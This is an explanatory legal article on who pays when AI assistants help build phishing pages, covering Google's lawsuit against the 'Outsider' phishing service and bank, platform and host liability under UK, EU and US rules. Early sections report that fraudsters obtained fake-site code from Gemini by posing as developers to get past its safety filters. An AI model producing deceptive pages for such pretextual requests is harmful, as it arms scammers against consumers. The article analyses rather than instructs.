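# Who bears liability when general-purpose AI assistants help assemble fraud tools

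## How do AI assistants end up helping a fraud, and who is involved?

Phishing means tricking people into giving up passwords, codes or card details by posing as someone they trust, such as a bank or a delivery firm. It usually involves a fake web page, which used to take some programming skill to make or money to buy. General-purpose AI assistants, such as Google's Gemini or OpenAI's ChatGPT, answer requests and write text or code, and will now produce an ordinary-looking page for anyone who can describe it. If a fraudster uses that page and people lose money, the loss may fall on the fraudster, the victims, their banks, the platforms that carried the fraud, the company behind the assistant (the AI provider), or the programmers whose free code went into the page.

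### Google's suit against Outsider

On 12 June 2026 Google sued the makers of a phishing service called "Outsider" in a federal court in Manhattan. The suit was Google's first over the misuse of Gemini in scams against American consumers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google sues suspected AI scam network* (2026). Outsider's operators rented their software to other criminals for as little as $88 a week. Subscribers got more than 290 templates imitating brokerages, phone carriers, shipping companies, state motor vehicle departments and toll agencies, plus a dashboard for tracking a campaign and tools for collecting what victims typed.

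Google alleges that the operators also taught subscribers to go beyond the templates. Its complaint reproduces screenshots from tutorial videos that allegedly show people asking Gemini for the code of a "gift redemption" page and then putting it into the Outsider software. Google says members could make "convincing duplicates of virtually any legitimate website in minutes" this way. Even if Google's allegations are true, Gemini played a limited part. It wrote the visible page, while the criminals' own software collected the victims' data. The kit also had hundreds of templates that needed no assistant. Anyone who wants to hold an AI provider liable for such a fraud will have to say how much difference the assistant made.

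*Google Joins the Fight Against Fraud*, by the law firm Baird Holm, quotes the complaint as linking more than 1.59 million web addresses to Outsider between 14 November 2025 and 14 April 2026. Google's *How we're combatting AI scams with security, legislation and more*, a blog post published with the suit, counts 9,000 fake websites in recent activity, so the fraudsters seem to have used well over a hundred addresses for each site. Over two weeks in May, the network sent Android users 2.5 million messages with links to Outsider pages, and users flagged 55,000 texts as spam, roughly one for every 45 sent. Google says there were hundreds of thousands of victims, with losses "in the millions".

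The FBI's figures are far larger. *FBI takes down massive China-based cybercrime network that caused $1.9B in losses*, from CyberScoop, reports that the FBI announced a parallel operation, "Ghost Hook", on the same day. The FBI attributes an estimated $1.9 billion in losses across 55 countries to the service since July 2023, and at least 3.87 million stolen cards, or about $490 a card. But those totals include the two years before the service's operators released the current version in July 2025. PYMNTS's *AI Scam Surge Prompts Google to File Lawsuit* separates the FBI's totals from Google's estimate for the recent campaign. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *FBI dismantles Chinese phishing service that coached buyers to generate scam sites* puts the AI-generated sites and the $1.9 billion side by side, so a reader could easily miss the difference. Neither set of figures isolates the losses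 from pages that Gemini wrote, so the $1.9 billion does not measure the losses attributable to AI assistants.

Yona's *Google Turns To RICO in Battle Against 'Outsider Enterprise' Cybercriminals* sets out two groups of claims by Google. The first is under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a 1970 statute against organised crime that also lets private parties sue. Google alleges repeated wire fraud (fraud by electronic communication) and a conspiracy to commit it through a criminal enterprise. The second is under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, and covers trademark infringement, unfair competition and false advertising. Google seeks unspecified damages and orders to stop the operation. Brittain (2026), in *Google targets AI-powered phishing in New York lawsuit*, gives the case's formal name as Google v. Does 1-25. American courts use "Doe" for a defendant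 whose name the plaintiff does not know.

The court quickly issued a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure that holds until a fuller hearing, and barred the service from operating anywhere in the world, according to ChatAI's *Google Sues Chinese Phishing Group for Using Gemini AI* (2026), an AI-assisted digest of a trade-press report. Later, apparently on 26 June, a judge barred the enterprise from having its members use Gemini and other AI tools for text-message scams, as Law360 reported in *Google Gets Judge To Block 'Outsider Enterprise' Phishing*. That is the latest reported step in the case, and no award of money has been reported.

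Google appears in this case as the injured party. It complains about the use of its trademarks and the abuse of its cloud services. The court does not have to decide whether Google owes anything to the people who lost money. A victim who wanted to sue Google or any other AI provider would have to start a separate case on different legal grounds.

### What an AI provider can see

According to the software company Hexnode's summary of the suit, the fraudsters sent Gemini requests that looked like legitimate web development. The summary describes no compromise of Gemini itself. Denish, a reporter for the Morning Telegraph, writes that the users got past Gemini's safety filters by posing as developers who wanted help with code.

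A thief can pose as an honest business because the request contains little evidence of fraud. A page where customers redeem a gift, sign in or pay a toll looks much the same whoever commissions it, with a logo, a few boxes to fill in and a button. The thief's page is fraudulent because the thief has no right to use the name at the top, steals the data visitors enter, and brings them there with a deceptive text message. Most of these facts don't appear in the conversation with the assistant, and some aren't yet true when it writes the code.

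An AI provider that runs its assistant on its own servers can generally see each request, the account it came from, any uploaded files and the assistant's reply. It can also look for patterns across accounts, such as many near-identical requests for pages in the name of one bank. It generally cannot see how a user changes the code after copying it, where the page goes online, whom the fraudster contacts or what happens to the data. A request that names a real bank is more suspicious than one for a generic page, though the bank's own contractors and people who run anti-phishing training may make similar requests. Researchers have tested how often assistants refuse such requests, and the results bear on whether a provider took reasonable care.

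How much a provider sees also depends on what else it sells. A company whose assistant both writes and publishes a site can inspect the page at its public address. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control, sees none of the requests. Google could see more than most AI providers because it also supplies Android messaging, warnings about dangerous websites and online storage. According to the Washington Examiner, the Outsider software at one point backed up stolen data to Google Drive, and Google later found and blocked the accounts.

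A provider's knowledge also changes over time. Yona reports that Google added safeguards and detection systems after it recognised that the enterprise was using Gemini. From then on, Google knew that fraudsters were using its assistant in this way, but that is different from knowing that a particular user's gift page would be used to steal from a particular person. Much of the argument over an AI provider's liability is about whether general knowledge of misuse is enough to make the provider liable.

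### Why suing the fraudsters seldom repays victims

The fraudsters are plainly liable for what they steal, but victims would have trouble collecting from them. CyberScoop reports that Google does not know the real names of the people behind Outsider, and a court order for payment is worth little against someone nobody can find. If they are in China, as Google alleges, a victim with an American judgment would still have to get it enforced there, against people who have every reason to keep their money out of reach.

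Even notifying such defendants of a lawsuit can lead to a dispute. In February 2026, a Manhattan judge hearing Google's suit against another alleged phishing enterprise in China had to decide whether electronic notice was enough, after an appeals court had required service by mail in an unrelated copyright or trademark case over "Baby Shark". Brush (2026), in *'Baby Shark' Ruling Doesn't Stop Google Anti-Phishing Fight*, reports that the judge accepted electronic notice and granted the injunction. Google can afford to argue the point, but a person who has lost 2,000 dollars probably can't, since the lawyer would cost more than the claim.

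In an earlier case about a network of more than ten million hijacked devices, the court found that the defendants would probably not comply with an order to pay money. That finding, in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Google LLC v. Does 1–25* (2025), helped to justify an injunction, because courts prefer to award damages where damages would do the job. (The case shares its name with the Outsider suit only because both sets of defendants are anonymous.)

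The FBI seized about $100,000 in cryptocurrency from Outsider, according to SecurityWeek. That is about five cents for every $1,000 of the estimated $1.9 billion in losses, and someone would still have to decide which victims should get it.

Legal action does more to disrupt these groups than to repay victims. The FBI's operation seized servers and thousands of web domains registered through American providers, and each domain had been used in a fraud. It is less clear whether the disruption will last. In November 2025 Google sued the sellers of a similar kit, "Lighthouse", which it said offered over 600 templates imitating more than 400 organisations (Krebs on Security, 2025). Seven months later it sued again over Outsider. In *Google Is Suing Chinese Scammers Who Are Using Gemini*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) supports the newer suit but doubts that it will have any effect.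 Even a completely successful suit would protect only future victims. To recover their money, existing victims need to pursue someone who is solvent and within reach of a court.

### The chain, and two victims

Many parties stand between the person who plans a fraud and the person who loses money to it. They differ in what they did and in what they could have known at the time.

| Party | Part in the fraud | What it could know before the loss |
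|---|---|---|
| Fraudster | Runs the deception and takes the money | The whole plan |
| Kit seller | Rents out templates and the software that collects victims' data | That its customers are fraudsters |
| AI provider | Offers the assistant that writes the page | The requests and the code, but usually not the later use |
| Open-source author | Publishes free components that anyone may copy | Usually nothing about a particular user |
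| Site host | Puts the page online | The finished page, its address and any complaints |
| Message carrier | Delivers the text, email or advertisement that brings people to the page | Sending patterns and, on some services, the links |
| Banks | Send and receive the payment | The customer's habits and the history of the receiving account |
| Impersonated brand | Has its name and logo copied | Reports from its own customers |
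| Victim | Makes the payment or hands over the details | What the message and the page show |

A single row can cover several groups. In the Outsider network, as PYMNTS describes it, one group ran the SIM cards and modems for sending texts in bulk, and another turned the stolen details into money and laundered it. Google fits several rows because it was an AI provider, an impersonated brand, a supplier of messaging software and, through Drive, a host for what the thieves took.

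Apart from the fraudster, the kit seller is the easiest party to blame, because a phishing kit has hardly any honest use. Most of the legal difficulty concerns dual-use tools such as AI assistants, code libraries and site builders, which have substantial lawful uses but can also be used to commit crimes.

In a hypothetical case, a novice who cannot program asks an AI assistant for a page that looks like a bank's. The assistant writes it and adds some open-source libraries, free components that programmers publish for others to use. The novice puts the page online through a commercial site builder and texts out links to it. No kit seller is involved, and nobody at the AI provider, the site builder or the open-source projects has heard of the novice.

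Ana follows the link to a page that persuades her that her savings are in danger. She logs in to her real bank and transfers 10,000 (in pounds, euros or dollars, depending on whose law is under discussion) to an account that the fraudster controls. Ben follows the same link and enters his card details and a one-time code from his bank. Thieves then spend 2,000 on his card without his knowledge. Krebs on Security describes phishing groups that load stolen card data into mobile wallets, so thieves could spend Ben's money in shops while he still has his card.

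Ana lost her money to authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which the victim is deceived into sending the payment themselves. Ben's loss was an unauthorised payment, because someone else made it without his consent, even though he gave away the code that made it possible. The same page deceived them both, but their banks may have to treat them quite differently because the refund rules depend on the kind of payment.

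### The legal terms

The novice bears primary liability, which is responsibility for one's own wrong. Secondary liability is responsibility for helping or encouraging someone else's wrong. Ana could try to hold the AI provider liable on both grounds. A secondary claim would be that the provider helped the novice defraud her, which usually raises the question of what the provider knew. She could also claim that the provider was careless in building or supervising the assistant. Because that claim is about the provider's own conduct, the liability would be primary, even though a criminal came in between.

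Both of those claims depend on fault, meaning that the defendant intended the harm, knew of it or failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness or intent, but it still has conditions. Under strict product liability, for example, Ana would have to show that the assistant counted as a product, that it was defective and that the defect caused a kind of loss that the law lets her claim for.

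That last condition is a serious problem for both victims because their losses are pure economic loss, a loss of money that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property. If a faulty phone charger burned down Ana's kitchen, the cost of a new kitchen would follow from damage to her property, but her missing 10,000 does not follow from any injury or damage. Courts are much more reluctant to make a careless stranger pay for pure economic loss, partly because money can move through so many hands that the number of possible claimants has no obvious limit.

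The person who first loses the money may not be the one who sues. If Ben's bank refunds his 2,000, the bank bears the loss and may try to recover it from the site builder or the AI provider. Recourse is the right of a party that has paid a loss to recover some or all of it from another responsible party. A bank with thousands of refunds from one phishing campaign has more reason to sue than Ben did, as well as better records and the money for lawyers. It still needs a legal ground for its claim, because refunding Ben does not by itself make anyone else liable.

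Compensation goes to the person who suffered the loss, who normally has to prove the loss and its cause. A regulator can often fine a company for breaking a rule without showing that anyone lost money, and the fine usually goes to the state. If a regulator fined the AI provider millions, Ana would still be 10,000 short unless the rule also gave her a claim of her own or the regulator could order repayment.

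## When must a bank refund the victim?

A bank's duty to refund depends mainly on who gave the payment order, the instruction that entitles the bank to take money out of an account. Ben gave no order for the 2,000, so his bank normally has to restore his balance. Ana's bank followed her order, so it owes her a refund only if a special rule covers people in her position.

A bank's duties are almost the same whether the novice made the fake page with an AI assistant, a programmer wrote it by hand, or a kit seller rented it out. This helps victims, who seldom know where a fake page came from and would struggle to prove that an AI assistant wrote it. The quality of the page can still matter, because European refund rules have an exception for very careless customers. Someone who fell for a near-perfect copy of a bank's page looks less careless than someone who fell for a page full of spelling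 mistakes. If AI assistants make fake pages more convincing, banks should find that exception harder to use.

### Ben's unauthorised payment

In the UK, the Payment Services Regulations 2017 require Ben's bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day after learning of it, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect Ben of fraud. The bank can make him bear the first £35 of the loss. He must report the payment without undue delay, and in any case within 13 months. The EU rules are much the same because the UK regulations implemented a 2015 EU directive (PSD2), but there the customer can bear up to €50.

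Under an exception in both regimes, Ben bears the full loss of 2,000 if he was grossly negligent in protecting his security details. Gross negligence is much worse than ordinary carelessness, and the bank has to prove it. A record showing that someone entered the right code is not enough by itself. Ben did give away a one-time code, and his bank will probably point out that the text message containing it told him never to share it. Ben can answer that the page looked genuine and asked for the code just when he expected to need one. The result depends on details like these, so it is hard to predict. If the bank skipped the two-step security check that the law required for the payment, Ben bears none of the loss unless he was part of the fraud.

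In the United States, Ben's rights depend on his card. If it is a credit card, the Truth in Lending Act limits his loss to $50. Debit cards come under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act (EFTA) of 1978 and the rules that implement it, Regulation E. With a debit card, he can lose at most $50 if he tells his bank within two business days of learning of the theft, and up to $500 if he takes longer. Payments Dive, a trade publication, notes that the $500 limit applies only if he reports the transaction within 60 days. After that, he can be liable for the full amount of any further thefts that an earlier report would have prevented.

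American law protects careless customers like Ben more than European law does. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised when a thief obtained the means of access by fraud, and a bank can't increase a customer's share of the loss because of negligence, even if the customer wrote the PIN on the card. Ben would therefore lose little in New York if he reported the theft quickly, while the same mistake with the code could leave him bearing the whole loss in London or Paris.

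### When thieves send a wire

Ben would be in a weaker position in the United States if he had typed his online banking password into the fake page and the thieves had used it to wire his savings away. The EFTA excludes transfers made through the wire services that banks use to pay each other. Courts have traditionally applied Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have enacted, to those transfers. Mayer Brown's *Second Circuit Poised to Rule on What Law Applies* (2025) explains that the test under Article 4A is whether the bank had commercially reasonable security procedures and followed them in good faith. If it did, the customer may have to bear the whole loss, even though a thief gave the order.

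New York's attorney general is trying to change that in a suit against Citibank. According to the ABA Banking Journal's *ABA files coalition amicus brief* (2025), the state alleges that Citibank's online security was too weak and that the bank unlawfully refused to refund customers for fraudulent wires. In January 2025 Judge Paul Oetken let the EFTA claim go ahead. He accepted the state's argument that a wire consists of three separate transfers, the first of which begins with the customer's instruction on the bank's website. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had argued in a supporting brief, *New York v. Citibank, N.A*, that the exclusion covers only the transfer between banks.

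Judge Oetken also relied on the statute's purpose. Claims Journal's *Citigroup Must Face New York Lawsuit Over Handling of Fraud Scams* (2025) reports his view that Congress wanted to protect consumers from sophisticated frauds involving technology they may not understand, and that banks were better placed to bear the risk. That reasoning fits AI-written phishing pages well, but banks have a serious counterargument based on the wording of the exclusion and decades of practice. Six industry groups told the court that the ruling had upset a settled legal regime.

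Citibank appealed, and the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, heard the case on 6 April 2026. The judges seemed receptive to the bank's position, according to *Citi Tells 2nd Circ. EFTA Exempts Wire Transfers 'End-To-End'* (Perera, 2026). The court had not ruled by 4 May, when the law firm Cozen O'Connor published *Second Circuit Decision Pending on Whether Reg E Applies* (2026).

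Citibank's *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers*, with updates for November 2026, makes customers responsible for transfer requests in their name "whether or not authorized", provided the bank acted in good faith and followed the agreement. The clause applies only as far as the law permits, and customers cannot sign away their EFTA rights, so it will protect Citibank much less if New York wins. The agreement now also addresses customers who let a third-party AI agent act on their accounts, where people may disagree about who gave the order. A New York victory would not help Ana, because she sent the money herself.

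### Ana's position in the UK without a special rule

In July 2023 the UK Supreme Court decided Philipp v Barclays Bank, a case much like Ana's. In 2018 fraudsters persuaded Fiona Philipp and her husband that they had to move their savings to keep the money safe. She instructed Barclays to send £700,000 in two payments to accounts in the United Arab Emirates, and confirmed to the bank that she wanted to make the payments. She later argued that Barclays should have seen the signs of fraud and held the money back.

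Mrs Philipp's argument relied on the Quincecare duty, named after an earlier banking case. Under that duty, a bank must make inquiries before it carries out an agent's order if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the agent is defrauding its customer. A typical example is a company director emptying the company's account. The Supreme Court explained that the duty arises because a dishonest agent has no real authority to give the order. Mrs Philipp gave her orders personally and clearly, so her authority was not in doubt. Barclays therefore had to carry them out and did not have to judge whether they were wise.

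The court let her pursue a narrower claim, that Barclays had been too slow in trying to recall the money once it knew of the fraud. In its view, regulators, the government and Parliament should decide whether banks must refund such victims. So under the general law, Ana would have no claim to a refund merely because her bank carried out a suspicious order.

### The UK's refund rule

Some British banks were already refunding victims like Ana under a voluntary code. In 2023 the code's members refunded 68% of the money their customers lost to APP fraud, while other firms refunded 17%, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study for the UK's Payment Systems Regulator. On 7 October 2024 the regulator made refunds compulsory for payments through Faster Payments, the system that moves most everyday transfers between UK accounts within moments. The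 Bank of England made a similar rule for CHAPS, the system for large same-day payments. The rules protect individuals, very small businesses and charities.

Suppose a fraudster tricks Ana into using Faster Payments to send £10,000 to an account at another UK bank. Her own bank normally has to refund her within five business days, minus an excess of up to £100. The receiving bank then owes Ana's bank half of the refund. If her bank applies the full excess, Ana gets £9,900 back and each bank pays £4,950. The banks can try to recover the money from the account the fraudster used, but sending firms have recovered only 16% of the value of reimbursable claims.

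Making the receiving bank pay a share was the larger change. Before the rule, a bank usually paid nothing when fraudsters received stolen money through accounts it had let them open. Now it has a financial reason to look for "mules", people whose accounts criminals use to collect and move the proceeds.

Ana's £10,000 is well below the cap of £85,000 per claim. The Payment Systems Regulator (2023) originally chose £415,000 but lowered the figure shortly before the rule took effect, partly out of concern for the finances of payment firms. Its policy statement *Faster Payments APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2024) estimated that the lower cap would still cover 99.8% of scams in full, and 90% by value. The compulsory refund would leave a victim who lost £100,000 at least £15,000 short.

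Ana could also lose her refund because of where she sent the money, a detail she would hardly notice at the time. The rule doesn't cover payments to accounts abroad or to crypto exchanges. It usually doesn't cover a transfer to another account in her own name either. She is still protected, though, if she never controlled that account, or if the fraudster persuaded her to move the money from it to a UK account outside her control. Mrs Philipp would get nothing under the rule even today, because her money went to the Emirates.

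A time limit of 13 months also applies. Ana would discover her loss quickly, but people who put money into fake investments often don't. Frontier cites data from 594 investment cases handled by Refundee, a firm that represents fraud victims, in which the average delay before reporting was as long as 18 months.

### How careful does Ana have to be?

The regulator expects a customer like Ana to pay attention to warnings, report the fraud promptly, answer her bank's reasonable questions about it, and report it to the police or let the bank do so. Under the regulator's *The Consumer Standard of Caution Exception* (2023), the bank can refuse a refund for failing to do one of these only if it shows that the failure was due to gross negligence. The bank cannot use this exception or deduct the excess if the customer was vulnerable in a way that materially affected their ability to resist the scam.

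If Ana's bank had shown her only a general message about fraud, it would have a weak case for refusing a refund. Its case would be stronger if an employee had phoned to say that her payment looked like a bank-impersonation scam and she had gone ahead anyway. Even then, the bank would have to address the fact that fraudsters often coach people to distrust such calls.

Banks differ widely in how they apply the exception. Frontier found one firm that had used it to reject more than 25% of cases, while others never used it. Firms identified vulnerable customers in 2% to 38% of claims. Firms that had belonged to the voluntary code applied an excess in 53% of cases, compared with 93% at other firms. Ana's refund may therefore depend on where she banks, though in a straightforward case the difference is probably no more than £100.

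The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a consultation for December 2026 and decisions for May 2027. The regulator is considering clearer guidance on customer caution and on transfers between a customer's own accounts, and may revisit the 13-month limit.

### What the rule has achieved

Frontier published its evaluation in July 2026. It used monthly data from 23 firms that together handle 95% of Faster Payments, a survey and 25 interviews. It compared the rule's first year with April to December 2023, before firms had seen the final terms. Because victims report scams late, Frontier counted only losses reported within six months of the payment. It also adjusted for a yearly summer peak.

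By this measure, losses fell by 21%, or about £73 million a year, and there were about 34,800 fewer scams a year. Banks refunded 65% of the money lost, up from 54%. Together they paid out no more than before, since they refunded a larger share of a smaller total.

It is harder to tell how much of the fall the rule caused. It applied to every firm at the same time, so there were no unaffected banks to compare them with. Frontier's best evidence comes from differences between firms. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their payments cut that rate by between 52% and 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut it by 23% at most, and some didn't cut it at all. One would expect this pattern if the rule was working, because the worst firms had the most to lose. But firms tend to improve after an unusually bad year anyway, and some had weak controls and were catching up.

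The interviews make the rule's influence more believable. One firm said the rule was the main reason for its new programme of fraud controls, and that its losses were then about 50% below forecast. I think the evidence gives good support for some effect but little for any exact figure. The Payment Systems Regulator went further in its announcement and attributed the whole £73 million to the policy.

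Fraudsters may also have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Losses to APP fraud through international payments rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier puts the rule's net benefit at £17 million to £29 million a year after firms' extra costs. If the rule caused the whole international increase, and if scams not yet reported fell at the same rate as the rest, the estimate ranges from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million a year. Frontier still thinks the net benefit is probably positive, because AI tools and the growth of online payments would otherwise have pushed fraud up.

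Published refund rates differ because they cover different claims. Frontier's 65% is a share of nearly all APP losses, including many outside the rule. For claims within the rule, the regulator's announcement gives 97% but doesn't explain the calculation. The regulator's data page (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026) puts refunds at 88% of the money lost, or £316 million over 18 months. That figure counts excesses and sums above the cap as unrefunded losses, so a victim with an ordinary claim like Ana's probably gets back more than 88%.

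The main objection to compulsory refunds is that they make people careless. The regulator's *Fighting authorised push payment fraud* (2023) records that many firms raised this objection when it consulted on the rule, and that they thought a standard as low as gross negligence would make people more careless still. Frontier found no evidence that customers had become less cautious. Banks rejected about 3% of claims by value for lack of care, and 0.5% because the customer had invented the fraud.

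These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Banks told Frontier that the caution exception is hard to use even when they think a customer was careless, so the small number of rejections may not mean that most customers were careful. A few firms also suspect that more claims are invented than they can prove. Only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew that the rule existed, and people can hardly take more risks because of a refund they have never heard of. The objection will be easier to test once the rule is widely known.

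### Ana in the European Union

EU law currently gives Ana no general right to a refund, because PSD2's refund duty covers only unauthorised payments. She has one limited protection. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check, before a euro transfer, whether the name the customer enters matches the account number, and warn the customer if it doesn't. A bank that fails to do this may have to refund a payment that reaches the wrong person as a result. A careful fraudster can get round the check by giving Ana the account holder's real name or by telling her to expect a warning.

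A new Payment Services Regulation will give consumers the right to a refund when a fraudster poses as their bank and tricks them into sending money. Consumers must tell the bank and report the fraud to the police. They lose the right if they took part in the fraud or were grossly negligent. The regulation has no equivalent of the UK's £85,000 cap.

Ana's claim would depend on whom the novice's page impersonated. If it was her own bank, she should get her 10,000 back. The EU impersonation refund would not apply if the page imitated a toll agency or a phone company, as many of Outsider's templates did. The UK rule makes no such distinction. Because an AI assistant can copy one brand as easily as another, fraudsters could choose brands that the EU refund doesn't cover.

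Ana might still have a claim if her bank lacked the required safeguards. Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* describes stronger duties to monitor transactions, in real time for instant transfers, and a link between a failure to monitor and the customer's refund. If Ana had never sent more than 500 to a new payee and her bank let 10,000 through unchecked, she could argue it had failed in this duty, though the bank would hold most of the evidence about its monitoring. The regulation also extends the free name check to all credit transfers, according to Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026), and gives banks a possible claim against online platforms.

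None of this helps Ana yet. The member states' ambassadors approved the agreed text on 22 April 2026, and a European Parliament committee approved it on 5 May by 50 votes to 2, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). In August the regulation was still waiting for formal adoption, according to the law firm Dudkowiak, which expected publication in the second half of the year. Most of the regulation will apply 21 months after entry into force, and the name-check provisions after 27 months. If it is published in December 2026, the new refund would start in about October 2028.

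### Ana in the United States

The EFTA covers an ordinary electronic transfer from Ana's account, but its refund right is for transfers that someone else initiated without the consumer's authority. Ana initiated hers, and under the statute it doesn't matter that a fraudster lied to her about why she should. Since 2023, Zelle, the payment network owned by large American banks, has required its members to refund victims of some impersonation scams, but this network rule has its own conditions and gives her no general legal right to a refund.

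Victims and state officials have turned to other laws, with mixed results. In July 2026 a New York judge refused to dismiss the state attorney general's suit accusing Zelle's operator of enabling more than $1 billion in scams (Pape 2026, *Early Warning loses bid to toss NY Zelle fraud suit*). The same month, a state judge allowed a suit against PNC Bank by Jeffrey Maas, a 76-year-old customer who lost $390,000 in a scam that began with a fake antivirus bill. PNC says it had no obligation to step in (Place 2026, *Should a bank ever be liable when a customer gets scammed?*).

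Both rulings only let the cases continue, and other victims have lost at that stage. Law360's *Citibank Defeats Texas Man's $20M NFT Romance Scam Suit* reports that a federal judge threw out a claim that Citibank had ignored red flags while scammers took nearly $4 million from a man's family trusts. Ana's loss is far smaller than any of these, so the cost of a lawsuit with such uncertain prospects would be hard to justify.

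### What stays with the victim

The table shows what Ben and Ana would lose under the rules in force in December 2026, if both report promptly.

| | Ben's 2,000 | Ana's 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Up to £35, or everything if he was grossly negligent | Up to £100 if the payment is within the rule, or everything if it is not or if she was grossly negligent |
| EU | Up to €50, or everything if he was grossly negligent | Usually everything |
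| US | Up to $50 | Usually everything |

Victims bear more of the loss than the table suggests because many never ask for a refund. Frontier cites survey evidence that only about half of APP fraud victims in the UK ask for one. A refund also does little to relieve the distress and shame that often follow a scam.

Once his bank has paid him, Ben has little reason to sue anyone else. In the United States and most of the EU, Ana still has to seek the whole 10,000 from someone other than her bank.

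## Do the platforms that carried the fraud have to pay?

The novice's page couldn't hurt anyone until a site host put it online and a phone network delivered the texts that led Ana and Ben to it. Other victims arrive through ads or social media posts. The companies behind these services make better defendants than the novice because they are easy to find, have money and can stop a fraud while it is still running. Whether they owe anything depends heavily on the country. American law gives online services broad immunity for what their users publish, while the EU is about to let banks that refund victims recover the money from a company that knew it was hosting a fraudulent page and left it up.

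That claim is part of the new Payment Services Regulation. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A Parliament committee approved the text on 1 December, and Parliament has scheduled its final vote for 14 December (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). Even if that vote succeeds, banks could not use the claim before about autumn 2028.

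### How a bank would recover its refund

The claim belongs to the bank because the refund rules make the bank pay first. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Payment services* (2026) describes how strict the current rules are: a bank must refund an unauthorised payment immediately even if it believes the customer was grossly negligent, and can only pursue the customer afterwards. Under the new regulation, a bank could go after the host in this way:

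1. The fraudster's page goes online through a hosting company.
2. The company learns of the page, usually because someone reports it, and fails to take it down promptly.
3. The page leads to a payment from a customer's account.
4. The customer's bank refunds the payment, either because it was unauthorised or because the fraudster posed as the bank.
5. The bank claims the money from the hosting company.

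Under Article 78(1a) of the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the compromise text of April 2026, a host "shall compensate the payment service provider for any losses incurred or sums paid" under the two refund rules in the fourth step. This applies when the host no longer meets the conditions for its exemption from liability under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's general law on online services, and the illegal content it stored led to the payment. The article's number may change on publication.

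A bank that has to refund a customer for some other reason, such as its failure to monitor her transfer, can't recover that money from the host under Article 78(1a). If the fake page imitated a toll agency, Ana gets no impersonation refund, so her bank has nothing to recover. The article gives Ana no claim of her own.

### Which services have to pay

Article 78(1a) names only "a provider of hosting services". That includes ordinary web hosts of any size, and social networks for the posts they store. An advertising system that stores an advertiser's fraudulent advertisement should usually count too. Phone networks don't count, because they pass on messages without storing content for their customers. A recital (an explanatory paragraph at the start of an EU law) leaves banks' claims against telecoms companies to national law.

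A European Parliament amendment would have made both telecoms companies and platforms pay if they left fraudulent content up after a bank notified them, according to *Shared Liability*, a critical paper from the Brussels think tank ECIPE. Mondaq reports that the governments then removed both duties from their version. The final deal restored the duty for hosts but not for telecoms companies. So when a fraud begins with a text message, as Outsider's did, the bank can use the new claim against whoever hosts the page, but not against the network that delivered the text.

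Telecoms companies will have to take measures against impersonation, including faked caller numbers. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU will have to ask advertisers of financial services for proof of authorisation and refuse the advertisement without it. Neither duty requires the companies to share the cost of refunds. Regulators can also act against platforms under existing law. In a preliminary finding on 3 December 2026, the European Commission accused Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements, according to PYMNTS's *EU Wants Meta to Beef Up Anti-Scam Protections* (2026).

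### What the host has to know

Under Article 6 of the DSA, a host is not liable for illegal content it stores for a user as long as it doesn't know about the content. To be protected from damages claims, it must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. A host that learns of the content or such facts can keep the exemption by removing the content or blocking access "expeditiously". The DSA sets no specific deadline, which is a problem with phishing because a page may do most of its damage on its first day.

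Most hosts learn about a fraudulent page from a notice. Article 16 requires every host to provide an easy way to report illegal content. A good notice gives the exact web address and explains what is wrong, but it counts as giving the host knowledge only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A bank's report of a copy of its own login page at an unrelated address should easily meet that test, while a vague complaint that a shop looks suspicious probably would not. The new regulation will require banks to send these notices without undue delay when a payment fraud began with online content.

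The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* summarises the claim as applying when platforms have been informed of fraudulent content and fail to remove it. The article itself is a little broader because liability depends on what the host knew, so the notice need not come from the bank that later claims the money. If the host's own staff found the page and did nothing, the bank might not need to show any notice.

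The drafting also has a problem that hosts will probably exploit. The DSA exemption is normally only a defence, so a claimant suing a host that has lost it still needs another rule that makes the host pay. Article 78(1a) seems to be such a rule, but one of the recitals refers to hosts that lose the exemption "and" become liable for the content, as if the bank first had to establish liability under national law. The bank has the better argument, since the article contains no such condition and a recital can't override it, but settling the point may take years of litigation.

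Technology companies opposed the idea. The trade association CCIA (2025) argued that the deal risked conflicting with the DSA's ban on general monitoring, which stops governments from ordering hosts to watch everything their users store. It also said the deal moved responsibility away from those best placed to prevent fraud. The monitoring objection is weak because the text expressly rules out any such obligation and ties the host's liability to content it knew about. A more serious practical problem is that a host that could owe 10,000 for ignoring one notice has good reason to delete content before investigating, and some honest small businesses will temporarily lose their websites.

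Who is best placed to stop a fraud depends on its stage. ECIPE points out that banks oversee and control the transactions. But a bank can stop only its own customers' payments, while the company hosting a scam page can take it down for everyone.

### Does an AI assistant count as a host?

The DSA defines hosting as the storage of information "provided by, and at the request of, a recipient of the service". An AI assistant partly fits that definition. It usually stores a user's conversations and uploaded files so that the user can return to them. The novice supplied the bank's name, the logo and the instructions, so the assistant arguably just put the novice's information into code. Some assistants also let users publish what they have made at a public link, and the provider is then clearly doing some of a web host's work.

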